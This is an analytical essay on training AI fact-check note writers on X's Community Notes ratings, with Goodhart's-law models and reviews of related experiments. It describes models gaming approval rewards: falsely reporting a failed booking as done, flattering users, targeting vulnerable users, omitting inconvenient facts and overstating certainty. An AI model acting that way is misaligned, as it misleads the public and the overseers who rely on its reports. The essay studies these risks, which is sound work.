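|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams and impersonation, which no political group defends, succeeded 39% of the time. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) also examined a year of X's data and concluded that the consensus requirement limits what the system can do about polarizing posts.

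Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute the election gap to the bridging rule, which they say holds back polarizing notes whether or not the notes are factual. But they didn't fact-check the notes, and people may write worse notes during elections. Among posts that Grok judged false in Wack and Warren's data, X displayed notes on 5.5% of those about politics and government, 8.4% of those about health and 10.0% of those about technology. A shortage of notes doesn't seem to explain the gap between politics and technology, because contributors wrote notes on a larger share of the political posts overall. Partisanship isn't the only obstacle, since the rate was even lower for false posts about sports, at 4.6%.

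Notes that cite a professional fact-checker are more likely to be rated Helpful. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 21.3% of such notes in the United States reached Helpful status, compared with about 12% of all notes worldwide. The rate was 26.9% for right-leaning contributors and 17.6% for left-leaning ones.

A link to a fact-checker apparently makes a note more credible to some raters and less credible to others. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) compares ratings for 20,000 notes, half of which cited a fact-checker. Those notes got higher ratings on average and more tags for good sources, but also more tags for missing or unreliable sources.

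### What do raters respond to?

Li and Bakker's field trial offers the most detailed evidence. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their AI note writer submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Grok researched each post, with instructions to find sources from across the political spectrum, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether to write a note. It declined 29% of posts because they were unlikely to mislead anyone and 7% because there was too little evidence. Li and Bakker adjusted the process by hand and didn't train a model on ratings, so their results show how people responded to a general-purpose model's notes without such training.

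Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average than the human notes, but by different amounts. After Li and Bakker adjusted for differences between individual raters and notes, the advantage was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Their main model predicts that the advantage disappears at a rater factor of about +0.55 and that raters further to the right prefer the human notes. That prediction comes from a curve fitted to all raters, so it may be less accurate at the extremes.

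People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating in 71% of 21,978 comparisons, and preferred the AI note in 54.4% of the rest. On X, where the AI notes had usually arrived later, 13.1% of them reached Helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. But the AI notes were also less likely to reach Not Helpful status, at 1.1% compared with 4.1%.

The reason tags give some idea of why raters preferred the AI notes:

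| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| *Among Helpful and Somewhat Helpful ratings* | | |
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| *Among Not Helpful and Somewhat Helpful ratings* | | |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
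| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last (p = 0.32). Its margin of error runs from about 1 percentage point fewer "incorrect" tags for the AI notes to about 4 points more, so the data don't establish that critics called AI and human notes incorrect equally often, let alone that the notes were equally accurate.

Also, only raters who chose Not Helpful or Somewhat Helpful can apply the "incorrect" tag. Because the AI notes drew a smaller share of Not Helpful ratings, they may have received fewer of these tags as a share of all their ratings.

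A rater who believes a false post may tag an accurate correction as incorrect, while a subtle error gets no tag unless a rater notices it. The AI notes in Li and Bakker's study could have been more accurate than the human ones, or they could have contained more errors that were harder to spot. We can't tell which from the data, because no expert checked the notes.

The tags suggest that a note writer can win better ratings through tone and sources without critics finding its notes any more correct. Some of the improvement in sources was real. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, gave the sources in the AI notes an average of 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting, compared with 3.21 for those in the human notes, though it had grades for only 58% of the links in the AI notes and 38% of those in the human notes. But an outlet's reputation doesn't guarantee that a particular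 article supports the note, as the link to the American Heart Association shows.

The results by subject are similarly ambiguous. The AI notes had their largest advantages on health and conspiracy theories, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker point out that authoritative sources are plentiful for health and conspiracy theories. Raters may have followed the links and found good evidence, or trusted the sources because they recognized the names.

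An experiment could separate the effect of accuracy on ratings from the effect of tone. Researchers could write four versions of each note: accurate and neutral, accurate and argumentative, and the same two with a factual error added. Raters with a range of viewpoints would each see one version, off the live platform so that no false note reached the public. If an argumentative tone lowered ratings more than a factual error did, an approval reward would do more to make a model polite than accurate.

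In R Street's *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform*, an analysis of 31,464 AI notes, Purnell found a similar pattern in raters' comments. Raters praised the notes for being direct, neutral and well sourced, but often complained that a note wasn't needed. Purnell attributes this complaint to the way AI writers choose posts, which can lead them to correct posts that make no factual claim. Li and Bakker saw their own AI writer take jokes and satire literally. In these cases raters catch a mistake that a fact-check of the note would miss, because every sentence in a note about a joke can be true.

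R Street's "verdict success rate", which was 88.8% for AI notes, is less informative about accuracy because it covers only notes that ended up Helpful or Not Helpful. R Street's other figures imply that about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes received either status. R Street leaves out the rest because many had too few ratings to judge.

The excluded notes also include those that X's algorithm held back because their support came mainly from one side. AI note writers wrote 13 of the Los Angeles notes, and any that never received a verdict would not have affected their success rates. Only 15.8% of AI notes on politics reached Helpful status, even though they did much better than human ones. A writer could therefore have a verdict success rate near 90% even if most of its accurate notes about elections never appeared.

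## Why might training on approval reward notes that are not true?

Li and colleagues, who proposed RLCF, warn that a model trained to maximize helpfulness scores might learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are inaccurate, which they call "helpfulness hacking". They reason that if rated helpfulness doesn't track accuracy perfectly, polished but misleading notes could become more likely to pass the threshold. They expect the risk to grow as models get better at assembling respectable-looking evidence for almost any claim. They cite experiments on other models but ran none on notes.

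The warning is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. Optimizing even a fairly poor measure often improves the thing it measures. The common short argument, that optimizing approval will damage accuracy because approval is an imperfect measure of it, is therefore incomplete.

### A toy model

Suppose every draft has some amount of accuracy, *A*, and some amount of polish, *P*. Polish covers everything raters like apart from accuracy, such as a smooth sentence or a famous source. Both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is

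$$R = 0.6A + 0.8P$$

Raters in this model care about accuracy, but polish affects their ratings more. The writer produces 16 drafts and submits the one with the highest reward. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

If accuracy and polish are independent, the winning draft's accuracy is 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 86% of drafts. Choosing directly by accuracy would have gained 1.77, but 1.06 is still a large improvement for a reward that depends mostly on polish.

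Now suppose that more polished drafts tend to be less accurate. If the correlation between the two is ρ, the expected gain in accuracy is

$$1.77 \times \frac{0.6 + 0.8\rho}{\sqrt{1 + 0.96\rho}}$$

| Correlation between accuracy and polish | Change in reward | Change in polish | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +2.15 | +1.60 | +1.45 |
| 0 | +1.77 | +1.41 | +1.06 |
| −0.5 | +1.27 | +1.22 | +0.49 |
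| −0.75 | +0.93 | +1.17 | 0 |
| −0.8 | +0.85 | +1.17 | −0.15 |

In the last row the reward rises by 0.85 while accuracy falls, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the notes were improving. But accuracy falls only when the trade-off is steep. At a correlation of −0.5, choosing by approval still makes the notes noticeably more accurate. An imperfect correlation between reward and accuracy isn't enough to cause harm. In the second row that correlation is only 0.6, yet accuracy rises by more than one standard deviation.

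The weights matter too. If the weights were 0.8 on accuracy and 0.6 on polish, no correlation between the two could make accuracy fall. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves a general version of this for bell curves. If the goal varies more than the error in the measure, selecting harder on the measure keeps raising the goal. The paper calls this case benign, although the measure becomes almost useless for ranking the very best options. The toy model does not meet this condition, because accuracy contributes 0.36 to the variance of the reward and polish contributes 0.64.

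None of the studies of raters described so far measured how accuracy and polish are correlated in real notes, so they don't show how steep the trade-off is. Across notes by different volunteers, the two probably go together, since people who take trouble over their sources may also take trouble over their wording. But training compares one model's drafts on one post. Those drafts may all rest on much the same research and differ mainly in how much of it they report and how firmly they state it. A draft that includes an awkward qualification would then be more accurate and less pleasing. The correlation could also easily differ between a post about a fake photograph and one about immigration.

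### Rare drafts that score too well

Accuracy can also fall in a way that bell curves don't capture. Suppose half of a model's drafts are careless, earn a reward of 0.10, and are accurate 40% of the time. Nearly all the others are careful, earn 0.30, and are accurate 90% of the time. The remaining drafts, one in a thousand overall, misread a long official report in a way that makes the correction look decisive. Raters like these drafts best, so they earn 0.50, but they are always wrong.

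| Optimization | Drafts that misread the report | Accurate drafts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 65% |
| Best of 16 | 1.6% | 89% |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 33% |
| Full training, drift penalty β = 0.05 | 10% | 80% |
| Full training, drift penalty β = 0.02 | 98% | 2% |

The reward tracks accuracy well among ordinary drafts, so mild selection for high reward improves accuracy a lot. Strong selection favors the exceptions, which are inaccurate drafts that still get a high reward. A developer who tested the reward on a few hundred typical drafts would have little reason to expect the result in the last row.

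In the theory of Goodhart's law, the harm from optimizing a measure depends heavily on how common very large errors are. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors do little harm, but errors that follow a power law, where enormous ones are rare but not vanishingly so, can make the measure and the goal negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, so selecting hard enough on the measure drives the goal to its minimum. Ratings can't go above 1, so the errors in a predicted helpfulness score can't grow without limit as they do in these proofs, but the misread report shows that limited errors can still do harm.

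A developer could check for some of this before training. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact formula for how optimizing one reward changes any other quantity. Applied to accuracy, it is

$$\Delta A = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(A,\; \frac{e^{R/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{R/\beta}\right]}\right)$$

The covariance and the average are taken over the untrained model's drafts on one post. Full training would multiply a draft's probability by the fraction. Accuracy rises if the drafts that gain probability are more accurate than the ones that lose it.

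For the bell-curve model, the formula reduces to (0.6 + 0.8ρ)/β, so a weaker drift penalty (a smaller β) makes the change larger but never reverses its direction. In the misread-report example, however, reducing β from 0.05 to 0.02 turns a gain into a large loss.

To use the formula, a developer would sample drafts from the untrained model, have fact-checkers grade them, and compare the grades with the predicted rewards. This should reveal a general trade-off between polish and accuracy. It would probably miss the rare drafts that misread the report, because a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including at least one.

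On summarization and safety tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found that best-of-n selection got close to the largest possible gain in reward for a given amount of drift, while two standard reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short. If this holds for notes, choosing among a moderate number of drafts is a safer way to raise approval than training, since the same gain would require less drift from text with known ratings.

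### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms of the law. These have different causes but can occur together, and all four could affect a note writer.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form and can't be avoided with an imperfect measure. It is the effect described earlier, in which the draft with the highest predicted score ranks first partly because of error. That draft can still be more accurate than the average one, as it is in the toy model when accuracy and polish are independent. Averaging the predictions of several reward models would reduce their random errors, but it wouldn't remove a preference for polish that the raters themselves share.

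Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches options unlike those people used to establish the measure. In the field trial by Li and Bakker, human notes cited 1.23 links on average and AI notes 1.51. Suppose that, among notes with one to three links, those with more links tend to be better. A rating model trained on these notes might give a very high score to a note with eight. The writer would then learn to add many links, though few raters would open eight pages and most of the links might add nothing. The drafts that misread the report are another extremal case.

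In the causal form, someone raises the measure without affecting whatever made it informative. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025) found in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* that the odds of people finding a note helpful were 2.70 times higher if it linked to an external source. This may be partly because volunteers who do careful research usually have something to link to. A model can add a link with almost no research, and once it does so every time, a link no longer distinguishes careful notes from careless ones.

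*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to favor length itself, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. In Li and Bakker's trial, the AI notes averaged 36 words and the human notes 27. They hadn't trained the model on ratings, so the difference isn't evidence of this problem, but it is a reason to monitor length when training on ratings.

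In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal exploits the measure. For example, a political consultant could run an AI note writer that earns a large quota with accurate notes about scams. On political posts, the consultant would submit only drafts that are likely to win approval and help one candidate. Each note might be true and acceptable to both sides, but the selection as a whole would favor the candidate.

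Manheim and Garrabrant include incentives that backfire in this category. They name them after a story about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras supposedly led people to breed cobras. X's quota allows a mild version of this, since an operator can raise its hit rate by deleting weak notes before they receive a verdict. A capable enough model could also exploit its reward deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its 2022 experiments too weak to do this, but considered it entirely plausible that later models could.

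### What a writer could learn

A model needs no intention to deceive for any of this to happen. Training makes high-scoring behavior more common, whatever the reason for the high score. These are some of the habits that could raise approval without making notes more accurate:

| Habit | Does it involve a false statement? |
|---|---|
| Choosing easy posts | No |
| Declining contested posts | No, since there is no note |
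| Softening or omitting a true point that one side dislikes | No, but it can leave readers with a false belief |
| Citing sources for their appeal | Only if the note misrepresents what the source supports |
| Sounding certain | Yes, whenever a guess stated as fact turns out to be wrong |

A writer could quickly raise its publication rate by choosing easier posts. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) sorted notes into topics by keyword and compared how often X had published them. The rate was 27.2% for notes about scams and fraud, 6.7% for immigration, and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. A writer with typical results that split its notes evenly between scams and immigration would get about 17 published per 100. If it wrote only about scams, it would get about 27, even if its notes were no better. That isn't necessarily a bad use of its time, because scams do real harm, but the higher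 rate would not be evidence that its notes had become more accurate.

A model would also learn not to write notes on contested posts, however false, if the reward for writing nothing were as high as the display threshold. People seem to respond to similar pressure. X has barred contributors from writing if three of their five most recent notes end up Not Helpful, and has graded raters on how well they agree with the final verdicts. *Auditing the Auditors* found that controversial posts received relatively fewer notes after the grading began, though other changes on the platform may have contributed.

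Some posts are contested for reasons other than partisanship. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the bridging formula to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line of disagreement, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided the political sides, X had published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement along the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But a model trained on such results could learn to avoid familiar partisan subjects and also vaccines and the war in Ukraine, the topics furthest from neutral on the second line.

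Omission is harder to detect because everything left in the note can be true. In the flooded runway example, suppose the airport did flood last night, though less badly than in the old photograph. An honest note might read: "This photo is six years old. The airport did flood last night, but less severely." The second sentence would annoy raters who liked the idea that the flood was a hoax. If it leads 30% of raters on one side to lower their rating from Helpful to Somewhat Helpful, the score from an evenly balanced jury falls by 0.075. With β at 0.05, full training would multiply the odds of the model writing the note without that sentence, rather than the full note, by about 4.5. Readers of the shorter note could reasonably conclude that there had been no flood.

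People often trust a source for good reasons, so citing sources for their appeal isn't always a fault. Solovev and Pröllochs found that notes linking to highly biased sources, on either side, seemed less helpful to raters, so approval does discourage some bad sourcing. The AI notes in Li and Bakker's trial cited Reuters 7.7% of the time, compared with 1.6% for human notes. Citing for appeal becomes a problem when the most popular source isn't the best evidence. For a disputed vote count, the county's own results page may be the strongest source, but a writer could learn to replace it with a newspaper summary because one side distrusts the county. The note would still be true, but it would send raters to a summary instead of the results themselves.

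Training on approval may reward sounding certain, which is the habit most likely to produce false statements. R Street (2026) reports that raters praised AI notes for their directness, and one of the tags for unhelpful notes is "opinion or speculation", so saying "probably" may lower a note's approval even when the doubt is justified. Suppose a model has evidence that a photo is six years old, and evidence of this quality is right 70% of the time. A note saying that the photo "appears to be" six years old scores 0.37. A note stating it as fact scores 0.42, or 0.10 if raters discover that it is wrong. The confident version averages 0.40 if raters catch a fifth of the mistakes and 0.372 if they catch half, both higher than the cautious version's score. Training would therefore favor the confident version, and 30% of those notes would be false.

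### Can raters prevent this?

A slanted note is less likely to win approval under the bridging algorithm than under a majority vote, because people on the other side have a reason to look for its faults. Bertani and colleagues compared English-language notes from the months before and after X adopted the algorithm. Notes and contributors both became less polarized, and the change among contributors also appeared among those active in both periods. This is consistent with writers and raters adapting to a rule that rewards agreement across viewpoints, although the study can't rule out other causes.

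There is better evidence that the rule discourages slant than that it improves notes in other ways. Estimated helpfulness didn't change significantly. Ten outside evaluators judged 80 notes from each period and gave the later ones higher scores on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155).

Opposed raters are most useful when an error helps one side, because someone on the other side will want to find it. They are much less likely to catch errors that nobody has a political reason to look for. If a note says the runway photo is six years old when it is nine, raters on both sides will probably approve it. Raters on both sides can also share a mistaken belief, and then their agreement adds little evidence that the note is true.

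Notes rarely get published when they divide raters along the second line of disagreement that Andreou and Sirivianos found, which is trust in health agencies. A false note that appeals to distrust of these agencies could win support from both left-wing and right-wing raters, whom X's formula could treat as opposites, but raters who trust the agencies would also vote and could keep it from being published. The same division can block an accurate note that relies on a health agency.

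Including raters with opposing views is also less of a safeguard if they try to match the expected verdict. *Auditing the Auditors* reports that after X started grading contributors on agreement, the average distance from the center of the scale fell from 0.52 to 0.41 for raters in the minority. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons. But if they were hiding their objections, a note could seem to have persuaded critics who still disagreed with it.

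Raters can also check the sources. Bertani and colleagues suggest that a Helpful rating typically requires this, while a rater can justify Not Helpful by pointing to one obvious flaw. They didn't measure how often raters open the links. If they are right, the ratings that get a note published involve the most checking, which would make approval a better guide to accuracy than a simple like is. Checking should work well for the runway photo, where one click shows the same picture with an old date, but less well for a note that cites page 212 of a budget report.

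Stopping a note also takes more than a few careful raters. With 50 ratings and the production penalty described earlier, each rater who switches from Helpful to Not Helpful lowers the score by about 0.017. If 5% of raters notice an error and switch their ratings, the score drops by roughly 0.04. A note that would have scored 0.45 still appears, unless enough of those raters use the "Incorrect" tag to trigger the stricter rule.

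Nobody checks a note's sources during training. The simulated jury that De and colleagues built doesn't receive the contents of the linked page, so it would give almost the same predicted score to two drafts with the same link, one dating the photo to six years ago and the other to nine. The jury can learn what accurate notes usually sound like, but it has no way to determine which date is right. In the toy model, accuracy would therefore have a much smaller weight when the jury scores a draft than when people do. A reward model with access to the linked page could do better, as could a separate check like the one X already runs on screenshots of sources.

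Volunteers still vote on every note before it appears, and they can mark down a note that the simulated jury overrated. This protects against many of the reward model's mistakes, but it can't correct a preference that the volunteers share. If they approve of confident notes and seldom catch the errors in them, they will approve the trained writer's confident notes too.

The vote also depends on volunteers having enough time. Indicator reports that almost 1.3 million people have enrolled in the program, but that there may be signs of fatigue. AI writers have helped raise the number of notes that reach Helpful status each day by 86%, according to Miller and colleagues. R Street calculates that AI notes needed 304 ratings per successful correction and human notes 908, so more notes don't have to mean less scrutiny for each one. But ratings per correction measures how efficiently a writer wins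 approval, so it would also fall if a writer learned to produce errors that raters don't notice.

A false note can spread before people finish rating it. Someone took a screenshot of the mistaken AI-written note about MSNBC's protest video during the rating period. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the false claim then spread and led to public accusations against the network.

Voting can't help if an AI writer learns to skip posts about immigration, because there is no note to vote on. People can still write notes on those posts, and 30% of posts with a Helpful note in June 2026 had no note from an AI writer.

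## What happened when other models were trained on human approval?

None of the closest experiments used a bridging reward. They rewarded models for pleasing individual users, convincing evaluators, or winning over an audience in which every opinion counted equally. De and colleagues selected notes by a bridging score, but they measured which notes people preferred rather than accuracy. This work leaves open whether a bridging reward would make notes more or less accurate. The results do suggest that the effect of training on approval depends a lot on whether the people or models giving approval can see the evidence.

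### Rewards from real users

The largest test with real users took place at Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users attach to about one in a thousand of its messages. They trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, varying only the weight on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million user prompts.

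| Weight on hearts | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

(The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons.)

People often leave a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, and the most heavily trained version sometimes did so in several consecutive turns while the user was still continuing the conversation.

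Han and colleagues don't report how accurate the trained models' answers were. They report that, in the training data, users often gave hearts to factual answers they took to be correct, but that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. The users' approval apparently contained some information about accuracy that the reward model didn't learn. The reward model had an AUC of 0.85 on new messages, the same as De and colleagues' simulated jury, so a reward model can evidently predict approval that well and still be bad at recognizing accurate answers.

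A side experiment by Han and colleagues is more encouraging for notes, which volunteers rate one at a time. They took a public set of comparisons, discarded one response from each pair, and trained a reward model on yes/no labels for the remaining responses. This model was only about 3% less accurate at ranking two responses than one trained on the full pairs.

Meta's chatbot became more cheerful because its users liked cheerfulness. A heart reaction is a much vaguer judgment than a note rating, but a note-writing model would probably also adopt the tone its raters prefer.

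OpenAI had a more serious problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days for sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

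Flattery is also harder in a note because everyone who rates it sees the same text. A chatbot can agree with each user in turn, but a note writer who sides with one group will usually lose the other's approval.

### When the judges can't see the evidence

Before that episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied training on thumbs-up ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using language models to play the users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool returned an error. The simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

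Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying but began talking users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Similarly, if a filter catches a note-writing model's false statements, the model might learn to mislead by omission.

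The failed booking is a fairly close parallel to a note writer's research, which raters can't see either. If a page fails to load and the writer relies on a search summary instead, raters can discover any resulting mistake only by opening the link themselves. Users of the booking assistant had no link to check, so the parallel is weaker for notes whose sources are short and easy to read.

Another of their results is less likely to carry over to note writing. In a task where the model acted as a therapist, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behavior. The model learned to recognize those users from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A note writer can't do this because every rater sees the same text. Even if one rater in fifty is easy to fool, that person's vote barely moves the note's score. Williams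 and colleagues make a related point about paid annotators, which is that a model that knows nothing about its judges can learn only tricks that work on them in general. Some weaknesses are common, though, such as not having time to read a long source.

The best-known experiment with human judges is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one small model to answer two-option questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each story answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

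| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

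Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The models seemed to have learned to convince people without getting better at the task.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more mundane explanation in the code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (fragments of words), but the training program cut them to fewer than 500. They estimate that this made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given any of the story, so it couldn't reward correct answers, and the model being trained usually couldn't find them. Training could therefore improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded.

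Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with the full stories, a newer model, and instructions to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They found that the program had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain models in the other two settings. Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was intentional, because human evaluators often lack information too.

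The new result greatly weakens the case that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead. But the original setup is uncomfortably similar to the proposed training for note writers, because De and colleagues' simulated jury can't check notes against their sources either.

Chandna and colleagues also gave the newer model the original restrictions. Its accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. Hiding the evidence from the reward model may therefore waste the training without making the notes less accurate.

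Part of the human study is still informative. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the story, but at 250 words a minute they could have read only about a fifth of it in three minutes. They approved far more wrong answers after the model was trained than before, so access to the source was not enough to prevent the increase. Volunteers on X have no time limit, but unlike those evaluators, they get no bonus for judging correctly.

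### Winning over an audience

A group's vote is closer to how Community Notes works than one user's thumbs-up is. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to win votes from 20 simulated people. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each time, the model wrote two versions, the simulated people chose between them, and the model learned to imitate the one most of them preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the simulated people's comments.

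Another language model, GPT-4o, then looked for false or misleading claims by comparing each message with the original product description, biography or news article. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Type of message | Model | Before training | Trained on votes | Trained on votes and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
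| Campaign messages | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| News posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Most of the rates rose, but Llama's news posts became more accurate. It is unclear how much of the damage came from competing for votes. After training on votes, Qwen's flagged sales pitches rose by more than half, from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15, even though the trained model won only 50.08% of its contests with the original. Chance could explain much of that increase.

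The results were weaker when El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by traits such as age and income instead of by a life story. The share of campaign messages with disinformation didn't change on average, and the change for news posts ranged from a 25% fall to a 77% rise. The gains in approval were more consistent. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's 56% of the time.

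Training with either simulated audience made populist language more common in campaign messages, and one trained model started attacking "the radical progressive left". A bridging reward would probably have prevented some of the problems in this experiment. Such attacks can win a majority vote, but left-leaning raters would keep a note containing one from being rated helpful overall.

A bridging reward would do less to prevent a politically neutral error like the one in a news post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The article reported at least 78 deaths, and the trained model wrote 80. The simulated people judged the posts without seeing the article, while volunteers rating a note could open it. El and Zou suggest that real people might punish fabrication more because they can draw on outside knowledge.

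Experiments on political persuasion give a better idea of what happens when people start out opposed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a chatbot's reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. X's note writer also uses this method, called best-of-n selection, but with fewer drafts.

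With open Llama models, selection moved opinions an extra 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Training the models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations had no clear effect on persuasion but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points. If X trained CN Grok to imitate Helpful notes, the imitation result may be the closer comparison. But that result could partly reflect the quality of the conversations, since some may have come from more capable models.

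The false claims appear to have been a byproduct of persuasion rather than its cause. Selection favored replies with more factual claims, and conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive.

Notes of a few dozen words leave less room for this mechanism. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), chatbots averaged 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. They were more persuasive than elite debaters, including former world champions. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words, sent at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

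The 2026 study prompted its models to persuade rather than training them to, so it isn't evidence about the effects of training. But it shows how poorly people can detect false claims in conversation. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

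Even among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on opposed raters to stop a persuasive but false note. However, these participants were having a conversation, not checking a short text for errors. Opposed raters may do better when they are asked to judge a note and have a link to its source, but neither persuasion study tested that.

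### Pushing a reward model too far

The amount of optimization matters as well as the kind of approval. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. Smaller reward models were trained on its scores, and a language model's outputs were then optimized to score well on the smaller models. With more optimization, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score eventually peaked and fell, because training can exploit a reward model's errors. The experiment didn't measure truthfulness, since the large model was only another measure of quality.

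Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved that the loss from optimizing a flawed reward instead of the true one grows as the reward's errors get larger or the drift penalty β gets smaller. Their general formula becomes simple if the drafts' real scores and the reward model's errors follow independent bell curves. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the real scores and *e* that of the errors. Full training then produces

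$$\text{real gain} = \frac{s^2}{\beta}, \qquad \text{predicted gain} = \frac{s^2 + e^2}{\beta}$$

With the earlier values of 0.05 for *s* and 0.10 for *e*, and β at 0.05, the predicted gain is 0.25 and the real gain is 0.05. Halving β would double both gains and the gap between them.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, averaging *n* reward models brings the result closer to the ideal at a rate of 1/√*n*. For the same example, with independent errors, averaging has this effect:

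| Reward models averaged | Predicted gain | Real gain | Drift from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

(Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

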